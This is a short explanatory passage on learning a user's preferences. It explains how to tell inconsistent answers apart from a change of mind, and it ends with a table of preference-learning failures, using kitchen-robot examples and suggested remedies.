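Inconsistent answering and a change of mind both produce contradictory answers, but in different patterns over time. If a person normally repeats 82% of their answers, about eight out of ten should match last month's. If only four match, a result that low would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. The person may have changed their mind, or an unrecorded circumstance may have changed. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) leaves the possibility that people change their minds for future research.

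| Failure | Example | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested context | The robot avoids a stove that is off | The overall score is good, but no test had the stove off | Test each important context separately, including "off" |
| Wrong cause | The robot avoids one corner of the kitchen instead of the heat | Its path stays the same when the stove cools | Change one circumstance at a time and ask the user for a reason |
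| Over-generalised rule | The robot keeps coffee away from a waterproof phone | The user corrects it near objects they never mentioned | Ask about borderline cases and store the exceptions |
| Inconsistent answers | The user picks both paths beside the same warm stove | Hidden repeats disagree without a pattern | Repeat the question, and stay cautious until the answer is clear |
| Changed mind | The user now lets the robot come closer | Recent answers agree with one another but not with older ones | Check whether the circumstances changed, then confirm the new preference and give recent answers more weight |
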